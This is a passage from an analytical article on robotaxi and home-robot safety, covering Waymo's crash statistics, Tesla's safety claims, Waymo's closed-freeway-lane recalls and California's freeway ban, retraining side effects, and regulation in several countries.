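| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
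| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The first three pairs of counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo gives. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact, so they reflect random variation but not errors in the benchmark.

The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time. But even if three additional serious crashes were discovered, the reduction would still be about 90%.

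Waymo's record is weakest in crashes where its car is hit from behind, which a careful driver can do little to prevent. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an estimated 169 for human drivers, and 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an estimated 404. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo wrote those reports, and a car that is hit from behind can still be partly at fault. At least one of the Waymos had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

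### Independent checks and objections

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. To account for under-reporting, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes from several robotaxi companies and removed those that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, which left only 22%. Waymo instead adds estimated crashes to the human total.

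Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the agreement with Waymo's injury figure is reassuring because the two methods make different assumptions.

The results by city agree less well. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate slightly higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. For San Francisco they used the whole urban area, where police recorded 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the city is five times as high, and the correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because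 Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. This weighting is sensible, but the 90% reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on it. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's current injury rate there would represent a reduction of about 47%.

Both studies rely on Waymo for the number of miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types, across all the companies that report. If one type of crash falls much more than crashes overall, its share should shrink. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8% of Waymo's own. The results of *Where ADS Crashes Differ* point the same way, although the mix of crash types can't show how many crashes there were per mile.

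The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage insurance claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars. The reductions were almost as large when it compared Waymo only with recent car models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reported in January that several researchers remain unconvinced. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark only partly addresses this objection, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder, which may explain some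 of Waymo's advantage in serious injuries.

Philip Koopman pointed out that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo reasonably answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Even if we excluded half of Waymo's miles as empty but kept all its injury crashes, its injury-crash rate would double to only about a third of the benchmark.

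Koopman also thinks companies should restart their count after a major software update, since a bad release could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At their usual crash rate, that means about three injury crashes a week, and an update that tripled that number would probably show up within a couple of weeks. Serious crashes are so rare that a tenfold increase would still mean only about one a fortnight, and the increase could take months to recognise. A good record over 271 million miles is therefore weak evidence that a recent update is safe.

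Robotaxis could also cancel out their safety benefit if their convenience adds enough traffic. At Waymo's current injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving. That seems unlikely, but the same calculation isn't possible for deaths yet.

### Why deaths take so long to count

If a fleet has a fatal crash at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

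$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Roughly 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them $3 / (1.1 \times 10^{-8})$ miles, or about 273 million, without a death.

Waymo's site shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. By the same rule, the upper limit is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles. That is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the result isn't convincing yet. The Los Angeles result is convincing, because with no serious crashes in 67 million miles, the upper limit is 0.045 and the human rate is 0.15.

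Waymo's record on deaths isn't clean, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a page from a Texas law firm, lists three fatal crashes involving its cars up to August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Waymo was among the vehicles in a multi-vehicle collision. Early reports didn't blame it.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back corner of a Waymo that had slowed to turn into a parking lot. Another vehicle then struck the rider.
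- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck an empty Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives a similar account from the police.

None of these accounts shows that the Waymo caused the death, though they come from early police statements and Waymo's own reports. Human benchmarks also include drivers who weren't at fault, so a fair comparison should count all three.

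By the end of August Waymo had driven roughly 300 million miles. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles in the areas where Waymo operated. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been in about 6.6 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's three fatal crashes are less than half of that. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 10% of the time, so the difference could still be due to chance.

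Some people have drawn firmer conclusions in both directions. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles gave Waymo a worse death rate than the average American's, which is about one per 80 million miles. But the two figures use different units. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. On the matched benchmark, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over the same distance. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* cites an analysis by the journalist Kelsey Piper, according to which Waymo is at least 3.2 times less likely than human drivers to have a fatal crash. The raw counts don't support a lower limit that high either.

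Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge fatalities separately. If its fatality rate and that of human drivers stay as they are, the difference would become statistically significant at around 600 million miles, which Waymo would reach in about a year and a half at its current pace. Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo has also simulated its cars in place of the human drivers in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it depends on the simulator being accurate.

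### Tesla's comparisons

Elon Musk and other Tesla executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that Tesla had compared FSD crashes in which airbags deployed with American crashes of all kinds, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, but only about 1.06 in which an airbag deploys. Tesla's method would therefore make a system that crashes as often as human drivers look three or four times as safe. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many recent safety features.

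The mix of roads can also make one driver look safer than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has two crashes per million miles in the city and 0.5 on highways. Someone who drives 40% of her miles in the city has 1.1 crashes per million miles, while someone who drives 60% there has 1.4. The first looks 21% safer, although they drive equally well.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. A Tesla manager had made a similar case in Europe, telling Swedish officials that FSD could save 32,000 lives. That figure comes from American data and assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would examine the basis for the headline figures. The Dutch regulator had already approved FSD.

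Tesla now claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead replies that crashes have increased faster than miles. From January to September 2026, Teslas with driver assistance on had 414 airbag crashes on city streets, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Tesla could reasonably attribute some of the increase to a shift towards city driving. By its own reports, the city share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% over roughly the same period, which would raise the overall crash rate even if the software were no worse. But that shift can't explain a higher crash rate within city or highway driving. To judge whether either rate rose, we would need the crashes and miles for FSD alone, and these crash counts cover all of Tesla's driver assistance.

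FSD with an attentive driver may well be safer than the same driver alone. But even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together, so it couldn't show how safe the car would be with nobody watching. Waymo makes this point to promote its own approach, but it's right that supervised miles are no substitute for driverless ones.

Tesla's robotaxis provide more direct evidence, but very little of it. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September 2026, or about 12 per million. By Reyes's counts, Waymo reported about 73 crashes in August, or roughly four per million miles. Tesla's rate seems about three times as high, but many such crashes are minor, and a remote operator was driving in a few of Tesla's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles, so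 outsiders often can't calculate a rate.

### A child in Santa Monica

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Waymo also compares its cars with a model of an ideal driver, described as "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". In January 2026, after one of its cars collided with a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, Waymo used a model of an attentive driver to defend the car's driving.

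The car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph by the time it hit the child. Waymo said at the time that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is plausible. If both brake at 8 m/s², the car needs 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph, and the human needs 1.2 metres to slow to 14 mph. A car at 17 mph covers the two-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so Waymo's estimate implies that the human would have started braking that much later.

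But the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. It was drop-off time, and the collision happened just 40 feet outside a school zone with a 15 mph limit, though the limit at the spot itself was 25 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed:

$$d = \frac{v_0^2 - v_1^2}{2a}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed before braking, $v_1$ is the speed at impact and $a$ is the deceleration. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so $v_0^2 - v_1^2$ was 17² − 6², or 253. For a stop from 15 mph, it is only 15², or 225. If the Waymo had approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child.

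Waymo's model is therefore good evidence that its car reacted quickly, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been driving more slowly. Many human drivers would have gone at least as fast, but some careful ones would have slowed down for the children. The NTSB is investigating the crash.

### Breaking rules without crashing

A company can have a very low crash rate and still break the same traffic law repeatedly, because most violations don't end in a crash. If one in 10,000 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injured a child (an invented figure), the 19 violations that schools in Austin documented would cause 0.002 injuries on average. A thousand violations would add only 0.1 to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, which is too little to notice.

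The violations still matter because one software fault can make thousands of cars fail in the same way at once. Regulators who count violations can find such a fault long before it shows up in injury figures. Crash rates also leave out blocked fire engines and how long a car stays on top of someone it has hit. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it off.

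### No comparable figures for home robots

Nobody can calculate an injury rate for home robots, because makers' announcements and research studies don't report how many people the robots have injured or how many hours they have worked near people. They do report how often robots finish a chore. There is also no obvious human benchmark, because people don't report minor injuries from housework to the police.

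The home trials so far would prove little about safety even if they had gone perfectly. Figure ran 420 trials with its Helix 2.5 models in 30 homes. If each trial took ten minutes, they lasted 70 hours in total. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, by the rule of three the robots could still injure someone as often as once every 23 hours. At that rate, an owner who used the robot for an hour a day could expect an injury about every three weeks.

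A company would need about 11,000 hours without an injury to show that such an owner would face less than one injury in ten years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working an hour a day could collect those hours in little more than a day, so the data will exist soon after robots sell in large numbers, if the makers record and publish injuries. Only hours with someone within the robot's reach should count, because hours it spends working alone provide little evidence about the danger to a toddler.

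Task success rates can't replace missing safety statistics. Suppose one robot completes 99% of its chores but burns someone with an iron in one of every thousand, while another completes only 60% but fails harmlessly, by leaving laundry on the floor. The second robot is safer around children despite its lower success rate.

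## Repairs, recalls and regulation

Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet in about two weeks without taking any cars to a garage. It takes much longer to find out whether the software has fixed a fault, as the company learned in 2026 when its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

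On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. A passenger in one posted that it "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips on 19 May.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two reasons why a car might enter a freeway construction zone. It may not recognise the zone, or it may wrongly prioritise avoiding another freeway hazard. The cars involved in April failed to recognise the closure signs, but Waymo leaves both explanations open for the May cases. A repair that only improves recognition won't help a car that recognises the zone and enters anyway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which two sensible goals conflicted. Waymo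 doesn't disclose how it trained the software involved, so outsiders can't attribute either fault to RL.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. In the first version of its report to NHTSA, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements but gave few details. The amended version of 2 July describes them. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. All the cars had the update by 29 June.

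Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but Barmann reports that the company did not announce the return of freeway service, starting in Phoenix, until 30 July. The cars may have driven on freeways without passengers between those dates.

According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

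California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November and another that had tried to pass a rolling police road block the next day. The three may be among the eight Waymo counted up to 6 November, or may be the ones it dates to 9 November.

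California's freeway ban covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't send empty cars onto the freeways either. After the ban became public on 17 November, the company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these three cities and the two Californian markets as the only places where Waymo had offered freeway rides.

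On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported that as of 30 November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

None of these 24 entries led to a reported collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* for the spring and Claims Journal for the autumn. Waymo called the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the 13 spring entries happened on only three dates. Cars running the same software can misread the same set of cones, which can put several of them among road workers in one night.

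It's hard to judge how much the June repair helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If its cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. The share of closures that the cars handled correctly would be a better measure, but neither recall report includes it.

In June, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counted this as the third Waymo problem to outlast a quick fix, after school buses and floods. He asked why Waymo didn't treat the fixes as recalls from the start, and whether there had been others that the public never heard about. He also noted that each recall followed prominent news coverage, but accepted that this doesn't prove the coverage caused it. The autumn events strengthen his case, but they also suggest that haste isn't the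 whole explanation, because the June update was a full recall remedy and Waymo kept its cars off freeways for five weeks while preparing it.

### How a repair can cause a new fault

When an engineer changes a hand-written rule, she can usually find the other parts of the program that depend on it. A neural network uses many of the same weights for very different scenes, so retraining it on closed lanes can also change how it drives past a parked lorry. For a small training step, the effect is roughly:

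$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

Here $L_A$ is the policy's error on the scenes that developers want to repair, $L_B$ is its error on another kind of scene, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The gradients $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ list how fast the two errors rise as each weight increases. The repair lowers both errors if the gradients point in similar directions, but raises $L_B$ if they point in opposing directions.

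Suppose a network has only two weights, the gradients of the two errors are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. A step against the first gradient reduces the error on closed lanes by about 0.1 and raises the other error by about 0.05. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and developers can't compute the change in error for scenes they don't have.

Road crews, for example, use cones both to close a lane and to guide traffic along a temporary one. A car that learns never to drive between cones may stop in front of fast traffic instead of entering the temporary lane. Changing how the car ranks hazards has similar risks. If a lorry jackknifes ahead, an empty closed lane may be the only way out, but a car that always puts avoiding construction zones above avoiding other hazards won't take it.

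Developers can reduce these side effects by training on old examples along with the new ones. They can also freeze most of the network and train a small addition, as Qualcomm's CLEAR project did. But training on old examples protects only the behaviour those examples contain, and a small addition may not be able to learn the repair.

A fault can also appear in a part that nobody retrained. In Waymo's school-bus problem, new prediction software interfered with older features meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles.

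Koopman reasonably asks whether Waymo's fixes keep failing because the company has moved towards end-to-end learning. The freeway events don't show whether this is the cause, because Waymo still keeps several parts of its system separate and hasn't disclosed which ones it retrained. The same fault also came back, so an incomplete repair seems more likely than a new fault caused by the repair.

### Testing a new version

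Developers run regression tests to catch new faults. These are scenes that every new version must handle before release. Many come from past failures, so a developer might keep a scene with a stopped school bus in the tests for years after fixing the original problem.

The average pass rate isn't enough to decide whether to release an update. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenes, and the new one fixes 60 of the failures but fails 20 scenes that the old one passed. The pass rate rises from 99.0% to 99.4%. If the 20 new failures involve slightly rough braking, the new version is probably an improvement, but if they involve children crossing the road, the release should wait.

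Regression tests also miss faults that are rare or that occur in situations outside the collection. If a new fault affects a share $p$ of some kind of situation, and the collection contains $n$ independent examples of it, the chance of catching the fault is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in one of every 2,000 construction zones, a test collection of 500 zones has a 22% chance of including one that triggers it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 6,000 zones. A simulator can produce that many by moving the cones and changing the weather, but if they all come from a few recordings, they may all be missing the same things. The tests also become less informative with reuse, because developers keep adjusting each version until it passes.

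As a further safeguard, companies can release an update to part of the fleet first. Waymo took 13 days to update all its cars in June. A staged release quickly exposes a fault that makes cars stop for no reason every day, but it is poor at detecting rare harm. A tenth of Waymo's fleet drives about 400,000 miles a week. At the company's usual rate, those cars would have about one injury crash a month, so even a version twice as dangerous could easily reach the whole fleet before anyone noticed.

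### Closing the road to the car

Restricting the conditions a car may drive in is often the first remedy because it is fast and doesn't change the policy. Waymo did this with freeways three times in 2026, and with fast roads that might flood. Such a restriction can't make the policy worse at handling roundabouts, and it is easy to verify because it is clear whether a car is on a freeway.

Restrictions on where the cars can drive work best when they are broad. A rule against entering known construction zones depends on Waymo knowing about each one, and crews can close a lane without warning after a crash. Koopman argues that companies shouldn't count on tracking every real-world hazard in real time, which a ban on all freeways doesn't require.

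Broad restrictions can move the danger elsewhere. A passenger who would have crossed Los Angeles by freeway now travels on streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways, so the detour may expose the public to more crashes of other kinds. The ban still seems justified because road workers' safety depends on traffic staying out of coned-off areas.

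Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, to lift the ban, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but this may not provide enough evidence quickly. If the standard were that cars wrongly enter at most one in 10,000 closures, for example, the rule of three would require about 30,000 closures without a mistake, or 600 nights at 50 closures a night. Waymo would probably have to supply most of the evidence from simulation, and the DMV would have to decide how far to trust the simulated closures.

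### Who can demand proof in the United States

American car makers don't need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify themselves that it meets the federal safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of these standards measures how well a policy drives.

Tesla's Cybercab has made self-certification more contentious because the standards largely assume a car with a driver's controls. Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard. The agency opened audit query AQ26002 on 3 September 2026 and is examining the data behind that claim, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply. A company that can't certify compliance can ask for an exemption, which federal law has long limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The query could show that the Cybercab lacks required equipment, but it won't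 establish whether the car stops for pedestrians.

NHTSA uses a reporting order to collect information about crashes after the cars are in service. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an unofficial copy of a Waymo report from May 2026, is typical. It covers a freeway crash that injured nobody but left the Waymo needing a tow, and it records the weather, the software version and whether the car was within its operating conditions. The order applies only to crashes, so it doesn't require a report when a Waymo drives past road workers without a collision.

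Recalls can cover such behaviour. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy, even if the defect hasn't hurt anyone. Most of what the public knows about the dates and causes of the closed-lane events comes from these mandatory reports. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it has no customers to notify and can install the remedy before it files, as it did in the school-bus recall. NHTSA doesn't have to approve new software before the cars use it. If a remedy seems inadequate, the agency can reopen the matter, as it has with its query into the school-bus recall.

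Anyone can also ask NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns one such petition, DP26010, about Tesla's robotaxis. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency has no record of a related crash or injury. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September and opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant it. By law, it has 120 days from filing to decide, until about 21 January 2027, though it often misses such deadlines. The videos can't show how often the cars speed, but Tesla has data that would, and the agency could demand it if it opened an investigation.

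California requires permission in advance. The DMV issues permits for testing and public service and approves the operating conditions, while the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger set of operating conditions for Waymo. The company then asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. This system let the DMV withdraw permission for freeway driving within days while the rest of the service kept running. It can't prevent every fault, though, since the DMV had earlier approved freeway driving.

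Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Other states generally require less. Texas, for example, now requires state authorisation but relies heavily on companies' own certifications.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants new state rules for emergencies and large events after stalled Waymos added to the traffic on 4 July. Kevin Mullin, who represents nearby San Mateo County in Congress, introduced a bill in July that would require companies to communicate better with emergency services. This might have helped the officers running the rolling road block, but only if the car could have acted on their message in time.

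### Approval before sale in other countries

Many countries outside the United States require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and several UN regulations set common requirements for this approval. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but not robotaxis in cities. It requires the driver to take over when asked.

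Regulation 156, on software updates, is the most relevant rule for a policy that changes after sale. The maker must have an audited process for managing updates, record which software each type of vehicle uses, and determine whether an update affects anything that the authority approved. If it does, the maker must return to the authority before releasing the update. This would be a stronger check than the American one on an update like Waymo's in June, but the maker is still the first to judge what the update affects. That is difficult to judge for a learned policy, because retraining can change behaviour that the developers didn't intend to change.

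In January 2026, a UN working group agreed on a broader draft regulation for automated driving and sent it for a vote in June. The draft would require audits, tests, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. A regulation adopted in June would normally take effect around January 2027, so cars on the road in December 2026 still fall under the older rules.

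The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules originally limited each type to 1,500 cars a year in the EU, and they require makers to report safety problems that arise once the cars are in use. Member states still decide where the cars may operate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than that of the average driver. An authorised company remains responsible for the car's driving after every update, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Britain plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and is using a separate permit scheme for earlier pilot passenger services.

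In China, national authorities control which models carmakers can sell, and cities license robotaxi services. A February 2025 notice requires carmakers to file software updates with the authorities and to treat any update that removes a safety defect as a recall. This partly answers Koopman's question about quick fixes, because the rule, as written, doesn't let a carmaker quietly repair a dangerous fault and call it an ordinary update.

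### Rules for robots in the home

A company can sell a home robot in the United States without a permit like the one California requires for driverless cars. Under general consumer law, a maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The law doesn't require a new assessment each time the robot's policy changes. It also limits what the commission can publish about company reports, so there won't automatically be a public count of injuries like the one for driverless cars.

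The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about software that learns. The maker has to assess the risks from the ways a robot is meant to change its behaviour over its life. Certain machines that use "self-evolving" machine learning to perform a safety function also need an assessment by an outside body. Those machines have to record data about their safety decisions. Machines must also log any safety software installed after sale and keep the log for five years.

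The reach of this requirement depends on how "safety function" and "self-evolving" are defined. If a robot folds laundry with a learned policy but a simple hand-written program limits its force, the maker could argue that the learned part performs no safety function and so needs no outside examination. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the maker retrains in a data centre and then sends to the robots. If it doesn't, the maker could change a policy every month without the policy counting as self-evolving.

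The regulation also leaves out household appliances already covered by the EU's electrical or radio equipment rules, and a maker might claim that a robot sold only for housework is exempt for this reason. The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, would fill some of the gaps. It requires companies to consider a product's learning functions when they assess its safety, and to report accidents that cause death or serious harm.

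Neither law limits how hard a humanoid may fall. Technical standards are supposed to provide that kind of detail, but they are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It requires the maker to identify hazards, reduce them and verify the protective measures. A new chore can bring new hazards, so a maker that follows the standard should repeat this work before releasing an update that teaches the robot to iron, for example. But the standard predates today's large robot policies and contains no test for whether a policy has kept its old skills after retraining.

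ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, including two-legged ones, addresses the risk that cutting the power makes them fall. Even when finished, it won't directly cover a humanoid in a living room. Factories can train workers and mark the floor around a robot, but these precautions are hardly possible in a home with a two-year-old. Koetsier expects humanoids to start working outside cages within about 18 months of October 2026, which may well be before the standards are finished.

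| Duty or power | Driverless cars in California | Home robots in the United States | Home robots in the EU from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before use | State permits | None | Usually the maker's own assessment, sometimes an outside body's |
| Limits on where the machine may work | Approved by the DMV | Set by the maker | Set by the maker after a risk assessment |
| Reports of harm | Crashes, largely published | Serious hazards, with limits on publication | Serious accidents, reported to authorities |
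| Action against one dangerous activity | The DMV can remove it from the permit | The commission can seek a recall or other remedy | Authorities can restrict or withdraw the product |

The main rules that apply to self-driving cars but not to home robots require public reports of individual accidents and official approval of the places where the machines operate. Homes also lack the outsiders who noticed many of Waymo's faults, such as police who filmed or cited its cars, schools that counted violations, and passengers who posted videos. If a home robot nearly drops a pan on a toddler, there may be no witness other than the child and possibly a remote worker employed by the maker.

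Suppose a robot starts leaving hot pans too close to the edge of the worktop after an update. The maker has no official map of homes with low worktops, so it can't exclude them all, but it can switch off cooking for the whole fleet until it finds a repair. This is the household equivalent of closing freeways to a fleet of self-driving cars. It works only if the maker learns about the problem, and most owners will probably just push the pans back without reporting it.

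Makers could equip robots to detect such near misses better than the law requires. Cass of iMerit told Koetsier that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the infrastructure for learning from failures. Building that infrastructure would mean collecting more video from kitchens and bedrooms, including from owners who would rather not share any. A maker could instead run the detection software on the robot and send only a short report, but it would then have less evidence to check the next repair.
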